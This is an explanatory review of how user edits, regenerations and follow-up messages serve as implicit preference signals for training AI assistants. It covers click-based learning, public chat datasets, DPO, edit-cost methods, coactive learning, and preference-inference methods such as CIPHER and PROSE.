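# User edits, regenerations and follow-up messages as evidence of what users want from AI assistants

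## What counts as implicit preference evidence?

After an AI assistant such as ChatGPT answers a request in text, the user may rewrite the answer, paste it into a document, ask for another, complain, say thanks or close the window. The company that runs the assistant can log many of these reactions. Developers and researchers treat them as evidence of which answers people prefer, and use them to train models.

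Implicit feedback is anything a user does after seeing a response that is treated as evidence about that response, even though nobody asked the user to rate it. Explicit feedback is a rating or choice that the user gives when asked, such as a thumbs-up or a vote between two answers shown side by side. By this definition, "that's the wrong date" is implicit feedback, because the user typed it to get the date fixed, not to rate the response. Usage varies, however. *The Era of Real-World Human Interaction* (Jin, Xu and colleagues, 2025) describes corrections as explicit signals and uses "implicit" only for cues such as frustration or disengagement.

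Explicit feedback is the more obvious thing to collect, but asking for a rating can disrupt the conversation (Liu, Zhang and Choi, 2025, *User Feedback in Human-LLM Dialogues*), and few users give one. Chang, Gomez and colleagues (2026), in *Your Mouse and Eyes Secretly Leak Your Preference*, cite an estimate of 1 to 3 per cent. Paid annotators do give ratings, but Jin and colleagues object that annotators judge isolated prompts outside any real conversation, so their labels reflect their own opinions and rules of thumb. A person with a real task has a stake in the result, which is why *Principled Fine-tuning of LLMs from User-Edits* (2026) assumes that users' edits are of reasonable quality.

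### The actions, and an email to Dr Lee

Suppose a user asks for an email and gets "Hi Dr Lee, just checking in about the report". The user can respond in several ways, and each has an obvious first interpretation.

| Action | In the email example | What it seems to show |
|---|---|---|
| Edit | The user changes the text to "Dear Dr Lee, I am writing about the report" | The user prefers the second wording and wants a more formal tone |
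| Acceptance | The user sends the draft unchanged | The draft was good enough to use |
| Regeneration | The user presses the button for a new draft | The first draft fell short |
| Rephrasing | The user asks again, this time for "a formal email to Dr Lee" | The first draft lacked what the new word asks for |
| Correction | The user replies "too casual" | The tone was wrong |
| Thanks | The user replies "perfect, thank you" | The draft met the need |
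| Copying | The user copies the draft | The user means to use it |
| Leaving | The user closes the window | The user wants nothing more from the assistant |

An edit is a change the user makes to text or code that the assistant produced. A regeneration is a request, usually made with a button, for a new response to the same prompt. A follow-up message is the user's next message after a response, such as a rephrasing, a correction or thanks. Some follow-up messages are pushback, meaning that the user doubts, disputes or rejects what the assistant said, or insists on their own position. A mild example would be "Are you sure people write 'Hi' to a doctor?"

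A developer can learn more from some of these actions than from others. Pressing the regeneration button shows only polarity, meaning whether the feedback is positive or negative. "Too casual" is also negative, but it identifies the fault as well. The edit supplies a replacement, and comparing the two versions also locates the fault, since the user changed the greeting and the verb but kept Dr Lee and the report. The edit may also reflect a latent preference, a standing wish that the user never states and a developer has to infer from behaviour. Perhaps this user wants formal language in every email to someone with a title. These are only initial interpretations, since one action often has several possible causes.

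The definition also includes behaviour that users hardly notice. Chang and colleagues recorded the mouse movements of 59 crowdworkers as they read answers from language models, and used their webcams to track where on the screen they looked. A model that used these traces was right 64 per cent of the time about which of two answers a worker preferred, compared with 55 per cent for a model that had only the text. Chance is about 50 per cent, so neither figure is high, but the traces did add information about preferences that the text lacked.

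### From search clicks to chatbot replies

Search engines used this kind of evidence long before chatbots did. In *Optimizing Search Engines using Clickthrough Data*, Joachims (2002) used click logs because searchers rarely agree to rate results, while logs cost almost nothing to collect. He also saw that people click on the most promising links among those they see, however good or bad the whole list is, so a click does not mean that a page is relevant. In an earlier search engine, three ranking methods of clearly different quality had drawn clicks at nearly the same average position, between 6.0 and 6.3.

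Joachims treated clicks as comparisons. If a user reading from the top clicks on links 1, 3 and 7, they must have seen link 2 and passed it over before clicking on link 3. So link 3 probably suits them better than link 2, and by the same reasoning link 7 suits them better than links 2, 4, 5 and 6. The clicks don't show whether link 1 suits the user better than link 3, or how well link 8 suits them, since they may never have reached it. Joachims used such pairs to train a ranking function for an experimental search engine that merged the results of five others. About 20 researchers and students at the University of Dortmund used the engine, and 260 of their queries with clicks served as training data. He then mixed the learned ranking with Google's in a single list, so that users could not tell which ranking a link came from. They clicked on more links from the learned ranking on 29 of 88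 queries and more from Google's on 13, with no difference on the other 46. The result was statistically significant, but it came from one small group with similar interests.

Like these clicks, the edited email is evidence of a relative preference, since it shows that the user preferred one wording to another but not that either is good. But clicks are of little use for assistants because, as Chang and colleagues observe, people seldom follow the links that a language model gives them, when it gives any. In a chat, people send more messages instead.

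Hancock, Bordes and colleagues (2019), in *Learning from Dialogue after Deployment*, built a chatbot that learned from those messages. After each of its turns, the bot estimated from the human's reply how satisfied the human was. If the estimate was high, the system stored the reply as an example for the bot to imitate. If it was low, the bot asked "Oops! Sorry. What should I have said instead?" and the system stored the answer for the bot to learn to predict. The first route uses implicit feedback. The second uses explicit feedback, because the bot asks for it, although the user answers in ordinary words and gives no score.

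The researchers measured how often the bot picked the real human reply out of 20 candidates. With 20,000 ordinary training examples, it did so 30.3 per cent of the time. Adding 60,000 examples of each new kind raised this to 39.7 per cent, but the gain shrank to 1.6 points when the bot started with 131,000 ordinary examples. The users were crowdworkers instructed to chat naturally, so "after deployment" needs some qualification.

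Hancock and colleagues reported two side results that bear on later work. First, a classifier that read the human's reply, trained on only 1,000 rated examples, detected dissatisfaction far better than methods that relied on the bot's own uncertainty. It scored 0.84 on F1, which accounts for both missed cases and false alarms and has a maximum of 1, against 0.56 for the best of the other methods. The user's next message therefore held information about the answer that the bot's confidence did not. Second, when they trained the bot on those of its own replies that seemed to have pleased the user, its accuracy fell from 30.3 to 22.7 per cent. Their successful method trained the bot to imitate the human's messages, which works in small talk because both parties play the same role. But someone who asks an assistant for an email to Dr Lee does not usually write the kind of text it should produce,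 unless they edit its draft.

### Two public collections of chats

Companies keep most of their chat logs private, so much of the public research draws on two collections. Liu and colleagues, for instance, study implicit feedback in both.

*WildChat* (Zhao, Ren and colleagues, 2024) collected conversations from two free chatbots on Hugging Face, a website for sharing AI models. One ran on OpenAI's GPT-3.5-Turbo and the other on GPT-4. Visitors didn't need an account, but they had to accept a data agreement and then confirm in a second window that the researchers could publish their chats. The first full release covers April 2023 to the end of April 2024 and contains 1,039,785 conversations from 204,736 internet addresses. In a sample of English opening messages, 62 per cent were requests for help with writing and 7 per cent were for help with coding. Only about 41 per cent of the conversations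 go beyond one exchange, so the rest contain no follow-up message to interpret.

A later release, WildChat-4.8M, is larger but noisier. *Adopt ≠ Adapt* (2026) reports huge spikes in daily conversations late in the collection period and excludes everything from September 2024 onwards to avoid most of the activity that looked non-conversational.

For *LMSYS-Chat-1M*, Zheng, Chiang and colleagues (2023) collected a million conversations with 25 models between April and August 2023 from a website where people compare models. The site is best known for Chatbot Arena, in which a visitor puts a question to two anonymous models and votes for the better answer. Visitors could also choose the two models themselves or chat with just one, and the collection mixes all three modes. Almost half of the conversations are with one open model, Vicuna-13B. *How User-AI Mistreatment Occurs and Matters in Conversational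 Systems?* (2026) treats the whole collection as evaluation sessions in which users probe and compare models, which seems too strong for the single-model chats. The release leaves out the votes because Zheng and colleagues wanted to examine their quality first, so researchers can use it only for implicit evidence of what users prefer.

The two collections also differ in content. *WildVis* (2024), which presents a tool for browsing both, finds a cluster of requests for image-generator prompts in WildChat and one of chemistry questions in LMSYS-Chat-1M. WildChat also includes hashed IP addresses, which researchers can use to guess which conversations belong to the same person. In explaining its choice of WildChat, *Priming, Path-dependence, and Plasticity* (2026) notes that LMSYS-Chat-1M has less of this kind of information.

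Both collections consist of messages plus a few facts about the session. If the user pasted the email into another program and changed "Hi" to "Dear" there, neither collection would show it. Evidence about edits therefore has to come from elsewhere, such as the logs of writing and coding assistants or experiments in which a language model simulates the user.

### How feedback becomes training

Developers usually build an assistant in stages. In pre-training, a language model learns to predict text from a very large collection. In supervised fine-tuning, it learns to answer requests by training on examples with suitable answers. Zhao and colleagues fine-tuned Llama-2 7B, a small open model from Meta, in this way on the raw WildChat conversations. The result scored 6.35 out of 10 on MT-bench, a set of test questions on which GPT-4 grades the answers, compared with 6.26 for Meta's own chat version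 of the model. The training did not weigh users' reactions, so the model learned to copy ChatGPT's answers whether the user had thanked the chatbot or sworn at it.

Zheng and colleagues used their unreleased votes to select training examples that users liked. They fine-tuned the same Llama model on 39,000 conversations with open models, chosen by user votes, and it scored 5.86. With 45,000 conversations with OpenAI's and Anthropic's models, it scored 6.03. They attributed the gap to the open models' weaker answers. An answer can win a user's vote and still be a poor training example if the alternative was worse. The voted set also contained little more than half as much text, which may have contributed to the gap.

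A preference pair instead keeps the comparison by storing two responses to one prompt, with one marked as better. The edit immediately gives such a pair, with "Dear Dr Lee, I am writing about the report" ranked above "Hi Dr Lee, just checking in about the report". A developer can use many pairs to train a reward model, which scores responses as a person would. In reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), the assistant then writes new responses, the reward model scores them, and training makes high-scoring responses more likely. This lets people's judgements of a limited number of pairs guide the assistant on responses that no person has compared.

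Direct preference optimization, or DPO, trains an assistant on pairs of better and worse responses without a separate reward model. For each response, it divides the probability the assistant currently gives by the probability a frozen copy of the starting model gives. It then adjusts the assistant to increase this ratio for the better response relative to the worse one. Jin and colleagues use DPO with pairs made in two ways. When a user's follow-up message asks for an improvement, a model rewrites its earlier answer to make that improvement, and the rewrite and the original form a pair. When there is no such message, the model writes 64 candidate answers, a reward model scores them using that user's past conversations, and the highest-scoring and lowest-scoring answers form the pair.

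It also matters which model wrote the responses. On-policy data come from the same version of the model that is in training, and all other data are off-policy. If a new version of the assistant already writes "Dear Dr Lee", training it on last year's complaints about "Hi" will improve it little, and those complaints cannot cover faults that only the new version has. Hancock and colleagues saw a small effect of this kind. They compared gathering 40,000 answers to the bot's question "What should I have said instead?" all at once with retraining the bot halfway and gathering the rest from the updated version. The fresher answers raised accuracy by 0.4 points. Fresher examples of satisfied conversation did not raise it, which fits this explanation because those examples do not identify the current bot's mistakes.

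WildChat is off-policy for almost any model researchers train today, because OpenAI's models wrote the answers. Jin and colleagues were training a Llama model and did not want it to learn from GPT's text, so they kept the users' messages and replaced every assistant turn with one generated by Llama. The users were still reacting to the original answers, so a complaint in the rebuilt data may follow an answer that the complaining user never saw.

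## How can an edit be turned into a training signal?

In the email example, the user's request (x) leaves the developer with two texts: the assistant's draft (y), "Hi Dr Lee, just checking in about the report", and the user's edited version (ȳ), "Dear Dr Lee, I am writing about the report". The developer can train the assistant to imitate ȳ (supervision), or treat ȳ as the preferred text in a preference pair, with y as the rejected one. They can also ignore the new wording, measure how much the user changed, and train the assistant to reduce that amount. Each approach assumes something different about the user, and the assistant would learn something different from each.

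### Supervision: imitate the edit

Supervised fine-tuning discards the draft and trains the model to produce the edit directly from the request. If π(ȳ|x) is the probability that the model π gives to the edited text, training maximises the average, over all logged edits, of

log π(ȳ|x)

A language model writes one token (a word or part of a word) at a time, so this logarithm is a sum with one term per token. Training on the email would make "Dear" and "I am writing" more likely, but also "Dr Lee" and "about the report", which the user had not changed. "Hi" would become less likely only because raising the probability of "Dear" leaves less probability for other openings.

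This works well if the edit is a good answer, but users often stop when a text is good enough. Dr Lee still can't tell from the edited email what the user wants, and the model would learn to copy that omission. Edits also keep much of the draft's wording. *StalePO* (2026) examines Hindi translations that people made by correcting the output of an older system. On a measure that is roughly the share of words that differ, the corrected texts scored 0.426 against the older system's output and 0.517 against a newer model's. Because people corrected the old translations instead of starting again, a model that imitates the corrected texts picks up some of the old system's habits.

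### Preference: rank the edit above the draft

The preference reading assumes only that ȳ is better than y, even if both are poor. *Post-edits Are Preferences Too* (Berger, Exel and colleagues, 2024) argues that edits are a reliable source of such comparisons. An annotator who compares two plausible translations has to weigh fluency against accuracy, formality and terminology, and may have no firm view. But an editor writes the second text because they want something better than the draft.

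The usual way to train on such pairs is DPO, which comes from Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues (2023), in *Direct Preference Optimization*. For one pair, the loss, which training tries to make small, is

loss = −log σ( β log(π(ȳ|x) / π₀(ȳ|x)) − β log(π(y|x) / π₀(y|x)) )

Here π₀ is the frozen copy of the starting model, and σ(z) = 1/(1 + e^(−z)) turns any number into a probability. A larger β keeps the model closer to π₀.

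The formula starts from the Bradley–Terry model of choice, in which each text has a hidden reward r and a person prefers ȳ to y with probability σ(r(ȳ) − r(y)). Ordinary RLHF maximizes average reward minus β times the model's divergence from π₀. The best model, π, gives each text a probability proportional to π₀(y|x) × e^(r(y)/β). Solving for the reward gives β log(π(y|x)/π₀(y|x)) plus a term that depends only on the request, which cancels when one text's reward is subtracted from the other's. This leaves the DPO formula, so DPO needs no separate reward model.

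Before training, π and π₀ are identical, so both ratios are 1, the expression inside σ is 0 and the loss is 0.69. If β = 0.1 and training doubles the probability of the formal email and halves that of the casual one, the expression becomes 0.1 × log 4, or 0.14, and the loss falls to 0.63. Words that both emails share contribute about equally to both ratios and largely cancel, so training mainly affects the greeting and the verb. Each update also gives more weight to pairs that the model ranks wrongly. When Rafailov and colleagues removed this weighting, the model could degenerate.

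The loss would also fall to 0.63 if the formal email became half as likely as before and the casual one an eighth as likely. The model would then rank the pair correctly but write the preferred email less often. The model also can't learn anything this way from a draft the user accepts unchanged, because y and ȳ are then the same text and the expression is always 0.

### Cost: count the changes

The usual edit cost is the Levenshtein distance, the smallest number of insertions, deletions and substitutions that turns one text into the other. At word level the email needs four substitutions: "Hi" becomes "Dear", "just" becomes "I", "checking" becomes "am" and "in" becomes "writing". The cost c is therefore 4, or 0.44 per word of the nine-word draft. The developer first trains a cost model f to predict such costs by minimising the average of

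(f(x, y) − c)²

and then uses reinforcement learning to train the assistant to write drafts that minimise the average of

f(x, y) + β log(π(y|x) / π₀(y|x))

The second term is again a penalty for moving away from the starting model.

From this email alone, the cost model would learn that the draft had a cost of 4, but not which words caused it. It would need many other drafts to learn that "Hi" before a title tends to raise the cost. The count also ignores importance. If the user had changed only "report" to "invoice", the cost would be 1, although the draft referred to the wrong document. However, the cost model can learn from unedited drafts, which have a cost of 0, and it can score new drafts that no user has seen.

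That count is meaningful only when it compares a draft with the user's edit of that same draft. *StalePO* reports that scoring a newer translation system against old corrections can give better translations worse scores, because they differ more from the old wording.

### An edit need not be the best answer

The idea that a correction need only be an improvement is older than chatbots. Joachims had already turned search clicks into comparisons, and *Online Structured Prediction via Coactive Learning* (Shivaswamy and Joachims, 2012) presented a general theory of learning from the same kind of evidence. In each round of coactive learning, the system receives a request x and presents a result y, and the user returns a better one, ȳ. "Better" means that ȳ has a higher utility U, or value to that user. The system never observes U. The user may have considered only a few alternatives, so ȳ can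 be much worse than the best possible answer, y*.

How fast the system can learn depends on how much of the possible improvement the user makes. Feedback is strictly α-informative if

U(x, ȳ) − U(x, y) ≥ α (U(x, y*) − U(x, y))

for some α above 0 and no greater than 1. Suppose the casual email is worth 4 to the user, the edited one 7 and the best possible one 10. The edit then closes half the gap, which satisfies the condition with α = 0.5. Real users sometimes fall short of this or make a text worse, so the theory subtracts an allowance ξ from the right-hand side. If the user's edit had lowered the value from 4 to 3, ξ would have to be 4 for the condition to hold at α = 0.5.

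Their basic algorithm represents each answer as a list of numerical features, gives each feature a weight, and presents the answer with the highest weighted total. After an edit, it adds the features of ȳ to the weights and subtracts those of y. In the email, the weight on "opens with Dear" would rise, the weight on "opens with Hi" would fall, and the weight on "mentions the report" would not change.

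Shivaswamy and Joachims measure performance by regret, the average amount by which the presented answers fall short of the best ones. After T rounds it is at most

(1/(αT)) Σξ + 2R‖w*‖ / (α√T)

where R limits the size of the feature lists and ‖w*‖ is the size of the user's true weights. The second term halves when the number of edits quadruples, and they prove that no algorithm can improve on this rate in general. The first term is the average allowance divided by α, so it persists if users keep making bad edits. Weak edits loosen the guarantee without destroying it. At α = 0.1 the bound is ten times as high as at α = 1, though the actual difference in a simulation with search data was much smaller, because many of the simulated improvements exceeded the minimum. All this assumes that utility is a weighted sum of the features, which is a strong assumption for text.

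They also tested whether real users' clicks could improve search rankings, using records of 16 students who had answered questions with Google. They moved every result a student had clicked to the top of the original list, then compared the two lists using relevance judgements from five people. The new list was better for about 60 per cent of queries and worse for about 10 per cent. In most other cases, the clicks had not changed the order. The pattern held even for students who had unknowingly been shown Google's top ten results in reverse order.

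In some tasks even an expert can make only small, local improvements. *Coactive Learning for Locally Optimal Problem Solving* (Goetschalckx, Fern and Tadepalli, 2014) extends the theory of coactive learning to such tasks and aims to minimise the expert's total effort. This is close to treating edits as effort to be minimised, although the system still learns from the improved solutions themselves.

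### CoRLL: coactive learning for language models

Tucker, Brantley and colleagues (2024), in *Coactive Learning for Large Language Models using Implicit User Feedback*, removed the assumption of a weighted sum. In their bound, the second term depends on the learning method's cumulative loss, which is the total reward at stake in the pairs it ranked wrongly. If this total grows more slowly than the number of rounds, the term shrinks towards 0. They do not prove that a large language model achieves this, but the result shows what the learning method has to do well.

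Their algorithm, CoRLL, uses DPO as that method. For each prompt, the current model writes one or more drafts, and the system shows the user the one with the highest reward under DPO's formula. The user improves it, and the system stores the draft and the improved version as a pair. After each batch, typically 64 pairs, the system makes one DPO update. The updated model writes the next drafts, so they are on-policy or nearly so.

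Human editing would have been too expensive, so Tucker and colleagues used a second language model to stand in for the user. They trained this "expert" on existing preference data and treated its implied reward as the true one. In one condition, the expert wrote five answers, and the system returned the worst one that was still better than the draft. In another, the expert rewrote only the last few tokens of the draft. They trained a 7-billion-parameter model to summarise Reddit posts and a 13-billion-parameter model to be a helpful assistant. Rewards rose in every condition, even when the expert had changed only the last five tokens of each summary.

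For comparison, the researchers also trained models on conventional pairs, in which the model wrote both answers and the expert chose between them. GPT-4 then compared each trained model's output with that of its starting version. It preferred the CoRLL model's summaries 67 per cent of the time, and those of the model trained on conventional pairs 56 per cent of the time. For the assistant, the figures were 59 and 54 per cent.

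CoRLL also tolerated errors. When none of the expert's five answers beat the draft, the researchers could return the best of them anyway, which produced a pair that labelled the worse answer as the better one. Such pairs made up more than 35 per cent of the summarisation data and 45 per cent of the assistant data, yet the win rates stayed almost the same. In a smaller experiment with film reviews, stronger improvements led to faster learning, but even the weakest matched conventional pairs.

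These results are weaker evidence about ordinary editing than they appear. The GPT-4 comparisons cover only the condition in which the expert wrote a whole new answer, so the only evidence for partial rewrites is the rise in reward. The wrong pairs were also mild errors, since the system returned the best of the failed candidates, and the expert had been trained for the same task the model was learning. Tucker and colleagues reasonably count it as an advantage that users can introduce text the model would rarely find by itself, but this depends on users writing better than the model.

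### When each reading works best

*Principled Fine-tuning of LLMs from User-Edits*, by Misra, Pacchiano and colleagues, compares all three readings. The target is the model whose drafts need the least editing on average, with the usual penalty for moving away from the starting model. The paper makes two main assumptions about users. The first, called the "balance equation", is that if the target model would write the formal email four times as often as the casual one, a user is four times as likely to change the casual email into the formal one as to do the reverse. This assumption justifies using DPO on edits, where the model wrote only one of the two texts, even though standard DPO assumes it wrote both. The second is that, whatever the draft, the user has at least some probability γ of reaching the best answer in a single edit.

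One round of editing therefore reduces the distance between the model's drafts and the target to at most 1 − γ of what it was, which is a tenth if γ is 0.9 but nine-tenths if γ is 0.1. With supervision, the model learns to write what users write after one edit, so its error can stay at this level however many edits the developer collects. Training on preferences or cost avoids this limit, but each needs data that covers the right kinds of text.

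| Reading | When the theory favours it | Main difficulty |
|---|---|---|
| Supervision | Users usually reach a very good answer in one edit, or the starting model is already close to the target | Partial edits leave an error that more data cannot remove |
| Preference | The pairs cover the kinds of answer that the trained model might give | Poor coverage greatly increases the number of edits needed |
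| Cost | The other two conditions fail, but the original drafts cover the target's answers and the cost follows a simple rule | The cost model can be wrong about unfamiliar drafts |

To guard against a faulty cost model, the theory assigns each draft the highest cost that any plausible cost model would predict. Computing this maximum is impractical for language models, and Misra and colleagues did not run the cost method. Their experiments therefore test supervision, preference and two ways of combining them.

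The first combination, early ensembling, trains one model on the DPO loss and the supervised loss together. Late ensembling keeps the separately trained models and chooses among them during use. It tries each model once, then picks the one with the lowest average edit cost so far, after subtracting an allowance that is larger for models it has tried less often, so that less-tested models still get tried. Edit cost guides this choice, but no model is trained on it.

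The assistant, Llama 3.1 8B, wrote emails and summaries based on articles from four domains. Each domain had a preference, such as "structured, straight to the points, respectful, professional greeting and closing", but the assistant saw neither the preference nor the domain's name. The simulated user, Qwen 3 32B, saw the preference and edited the drafts to fit it. A "strong" user applied every part of the preference, while a "weak" user applied a random selection, perhaps only the length and narrative voice. Both users had the same ideal answer, but the weak user's edits approached it more slowly. Each kind of user provided 20,000 summary edits and 10,000 email edits for training.

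Each method then ran for 200 test rounds, always with a strong user. The table gives the average edit cost per token of the draft, over three runs. It can exceed 1 because a user may insert more text than the draft contained.

| Method | Summaries, strong-user training | Summaries, weak-user training | Emails, strong-user training | Emails, weak-user training |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No training | 0.95 | 0.94 | 0.51 | 0.49 |
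| Supervision | 0.54 | 0.93 | 0.42 | 0.45 |
| Preference (DPO) | 1.08 | 0.83 | 0.34 | 0.34 |
| Early ensembling | 0.21 | 0.36 | 0.34 | 0.49 |
| Late ensembling | 0.28 | 0.44 | 0.42 | 0.37 |

As the theory predicts, supervision helped a great deal with summaries when the training edits were thorough and hardly at all when they were partial. After training on weak users' edits, DPO beat supervision on both tasks, but only the email gap is convincing because supervision's results on summaries varied so much between runs. With strong users, DPO was better for emails and supervision was far better for summaries, where DPO left the user more to edit than no training at all.

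DPO may have done poorly partly because it tended to produce models that repeated themselves until they reached the length limit, although the researchers trimmed these repetitions from every method's output before scoring it. Early ensembling had the same tendency but still gave by far the best summaries, so adding the supervised loss apparently helped in a way that ranking alone did not. For emails with weak-user training, however, early ensembling did no better than an untrained model, perhaps because the researchers had to choose the balance between the two losses on a validation set that did not match the test set well.

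Misra and colleagues recommend late ensembling for its robustness. In the table, it trails the best method in any column by at most about 0.08, compared with 0.15 for early ensembling. But the researchers' own worst-case figures, which can't be calculated from these averages, are almost equal, at 0.159 and 0.161. Late ensembling also loses some performance by trying weaker models, so a developer who already knows which model is best should use that one. When Llama 3.3 70B replaced Qwen as the test user, the combinations again had the smallest worst-case gaps, but DPO's advantage over supervision on weak-user summaries disappeared (0.78 against 0.77). Both test users were language models, so these results don't show whether people edit in the same way.

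Berger and colleagues provide a check with human edits to machine translations. They trained a multilingual model on 7,000 corrected German sentences from Wikipedia and 9,290 corrected Russian sentences from Microsoft Office texts. For preference training, they used a variant of DPO that aims for a fixed gap between the original and corrected translations. They scored the results out of 100 with XCOMET-XXL, a neural model that estimates translation quality.

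| Training | German | Russian |
|---|---|---|
| None | 94.8 | 65.1 |
| Supervision | 97.0 | 93.6 |
| Preference | 97.2 | 72.9 |
| Both losses together | 97.5 | 93.7 |
| Supervision, then both losses | 97.6 | 94.8 |

The starting model could already translate into German, where preference training did slightly better than supervised training. When asked for Russian, it often translated the instruction and ignored the sentence. Preference training could teach the model to rank the human version above the machine's, but this was not enough to make good translations its most likely output. There were also fewer edits to learn from in Russian, since the editors had left 57 per cent of the translations unchanged, compared with 6 per cent in German. A developer whose model cannot yet do the task therefore needs supervised training first. Once the model can do the task, the rejected drafts can help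 improve it further, and in both languages the best scores came from using them after supervised training.

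## Can a model work out the preference behind an edit?

Fine-tuning on edits, as in *Principled Fine-tuning of LLMs from User-Edits*, changes the model's weights. A developer can instead write down what the user seems to want and add that description to later prompts, without changing the weights. After the email to Dr Lee, the description might be "prefers formal greetings".

Gao, Taymanov and colleagues (2024) developed this approach for writing assistants in *Aligning LLM Agents by Learning Latent Preference from User Edits*. They argue that fine-tuning a separate model for each of millions of users would cost too much and could undo the safety testing developers do before a release. A user can also read and correct a preference written as a sentence, but can hardly do the same with a model's weights.

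### PRELUDE and CIPHER

Their framework, PRELUDE, treats the use of an assistant as a series of T rounds. In round t, the user supplies a context xₜ, such as notes for an email. The assistant infers a preference in words and uses it to write a draft yₜ. The user then edits the draft into ȳₜ, guided by a latent preference. The aim is to minimise the total edit cost over all rounds,

Σ Δ(yₜ, ȳₜ)

where Δ is the Levenshtein distance in tokens. There is no separate training period, so the mistakes the assistant makes while it is still learning count towards the total.

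CIPHER is their algorithm for this problem. Each round has five steps:

1. CIPHER converts the new context into a list of numbers that represents its content, and finds the one or five past contexts with the most similar lists.
2. If it has found several, a language model merges the preferences stored with them into one short phrase.
3. CIPHER puts the phrase into the prompt, and the model writes the draft.
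4. The user edits the draft. If the edit cost is above a set limit, the language model compares the two versions and writes a new phrase that explains the change.
5. CIPHER stores the new phrase with the context. If the user changed little or nothing, it stores the phrase it had just used.

CIPHER prompts the model to explain an edit only when the user has made one, because otherwise the model would wrongly infer that the user has no preference. It also stores the context so that the assistant can keep different preferences for different occasions. For example, a user may want bullet points in notes on an encyclopedia article and a chatty tone in an email to a friend.

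### Results with a simulated user

Gao and colleagues tested CIPHER on two tasks, summarising documents and writing emails from notes. They took the documents from five kinds of source and the notes from four, and paired each kind with its own preference. For Wikipedia pages it was "bullet points, parallel structure, brief", and for notes about personal problems it was "informal, conversational, short, no closing". The assistant saw the text but not its source or the preference.

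GPT-4 played both the assistant and the user. The simulated user first checked whether a draft satisfied the preference and rewrote it only if it did not. Without this check, GPT-4 edited every draft, including those that satisfied the preference.

The table gives the total amount of editing, in tokens, over 200 rounds, averaged over three runs. MPNet and BERT are models that convert contexts into numbers.

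| Method | Summaries | Emails |
|---|---|---|
| No learning | 48,269 | 31,103 |
| One description, inferred from the first five rounds | 65,218 | 24,562 |
| One description, inferred again each round from all past edits | 57,915 | 26,852 |
| Five similar past edits in the prompt (MPNet) | 38,560 | 32,405 |
| The same, but the model first states a preference | 40,747 | 24,292 |
| CIPHER, five past contexts (MPNet) | 32,974 | 10,058 |
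| CIPHER, five past contexts (BERT) | 35,811 | 8,391 |
| The true preference in the prompt | 6,573 | 1,851 |

The best version of CIPHER reduced edits by 31 per cent for summaries and 73 per cent for emails. It also used far fewer tokens than the methods that put whole past edits into the prompt. Using a single description of the user's preferences for every kind of document made summaries worse than no learning, presumably because an assistant that has learned to write for children will also summarise research papers that way.

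The email result is harder to explain. CIPHER should help by finding past contexts of the same kind as the current one. With MPNet, about three-quarters of the contexts it found for summaries matched, but only about a quarter did for emails, which is what random choice among four equally common kinds would give. Perhaps the email preferences overlapped enough that a description from one kind of email suited another, but then the methods with a single description should have done better than they did.

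In a small test, three people also edited 20 summaries, some from CIPHER and some from the model that had the true preference. Their edits averaged 211 tokens for CIPHER's summaries and 98 for the others. But the researchers had told them which preference to apply, so the test did not involve their own tastes.

### Several preferences fit one edit

The user who rewrote the email to Dr Lee may want all their emails to be formal, or only those to senior people. Or they may have no view on formality and just dislike brief courtesies such as "Hi". The edit fits all three explanations, but each would lead to a different draft when the user next writes to a colleague.

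*From Weights to Words* (Wojtowicz, Nayak and Andreas, 2026) describes the same problem for choices between two options. The options usually differ in many ways, and a standard preference model treats every difference as an equally plausible reason for the choice. People rule out most of these reasons without noticing. If a student picks Brown University over Penn State, for example, people don't assume it was because Brown comes first alphabetically.

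More evidence narrows the set. Suppose the three explanations start out equally likely, and the next draft is "Hi Sam, just checking in about lunch", to a colleague. The user sends it unchanged. If a person who is formal only with senior people would do this 80 per cent of the time, and a person with either of the other preferences 10 per cent of the time, the probability of "formal with senior people" rises from a third to

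0.8 / (0.8 + 0.1 + 0.1) = 0.8

If the user later changes "the figures are a bit of a mess" to "the figures contain several errors" in another email to Dr Lee, a dislike of clipped courtesies becomes even less likely, because it would not explain that edit. It is still unclear whether the preference applies to senior people, people with a title or people outside the company, since Dr Lee may be all three. To find out, the assistant needs an email to someone who fits only one of these descriptions.

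CIPHER infers one phrase from each edit rather than eliminating alternatives. Its prompt includes the instruction to "only recommend those preferences that are widely used", which favours a broad answer such as "formal". CIPHER also tends to lose detail when it merges phrases. Gao and colleagues found that if some stored phrases included "second-person narrative" and others only "narrative", the merged phrase often left out the second person. The most common failure they found came earlier, when the model inferred a preference from an edit but missed part of it, often the wish for brevity.

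### Checking a preference against other texts

*Aligning LLMs by Predicting Preferences from User Writing Samples* (Aroca-Ouellette, Mackraz and colleagues, 2025) addressed both weaknesses with a method called PROSE. The model writes a text from its current description of the user, compares it with what the user wrote, and revises the description, up to five times. It then splits the description into parts, such as "use emojis", and scores each part against the user's earlier texts from −2 (clearly contradicted) to +2 (clearly confirmed). PROSE drops any part whose average score is too low. It would drop "formal in every email", for example, once the user had written a few casual emails to Sam. *PREDICT* (Aroca-Ouellette, Mackraz and colleagues, 2024) used a similar check in an earlier version of the method. It required at least two of the user's texts before dropping a part, so that one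 faulty score could not remove a correct preference.

The PROSE researchers built their own benchmark, PLUME, because they found faults in PRELUDE. "Short", "brief" or "concise" appeared in four of PRELUDE's five summary preferences, so a vague guess was often partly right. Edit cost was also a poor measure of how well the assistant had understood the user, since two drafts written from the same preference could need very different amounts of editing. In PLUME, the simulated user writes each text from scratch, so the assistant's draft cannot influence it. PROSE's results therefore concern writing samples, which are cleaner evidence than edits but which a writing assistant gets less often.

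Averaged over four language models, PROSE scored about 73 and CIPHER about 40, on a scale where 0 is the score of a model with no information about the user and 100 is the score of a model with the true preference. A version of CIPHER with PROSE's prompts scored about 61, so much of the gap came from better wording of the prompts. Checking preferences against other texts added less than 2 points. The parts of the preferences that this check removed were mostly harmless, such as "be concise and direct", which describes how the model writes anyway.

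Putting the user's past texts in the prompt, without a description, scored about 84. Gao and colleagues had found the opposite order, although their examples were pairs of drafts and edits, often from the wrong kind of document. PROSE did slightly better with GPT-4o, the strongest of the four models. Using both methods gave the best average, about 88. A description still has practical advantages, since it needs roughly a tenth of the prompt tokens and the user can read it.

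### When people do the editing

All of these scores depend on simulated users. In *A comparison of human and LLM-simulated participants in a writing style task*, Gröner and Chiou (2026) ran a simplified PRELUDE with both GPT-4o and people as editors. The editors adapted summaries of Wikipedia articles for an audience such as children watching television. The assistant learned either from the last five edits, placed in the prompt, or from a running list of inferred preferences.

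With GPT-4o as the user, both methods beat a non-learning assistant after a single edit, but then stopped improving. With people, the past edits brought no significant improvement across ten summaries. The list of preferences did, but only eight people used it, and they all seemed to edit by deleting sentences, with little or no rephrasing. Gröner and Chiou attributed this improvement largely to fatigue and concluded that neither method had helped.

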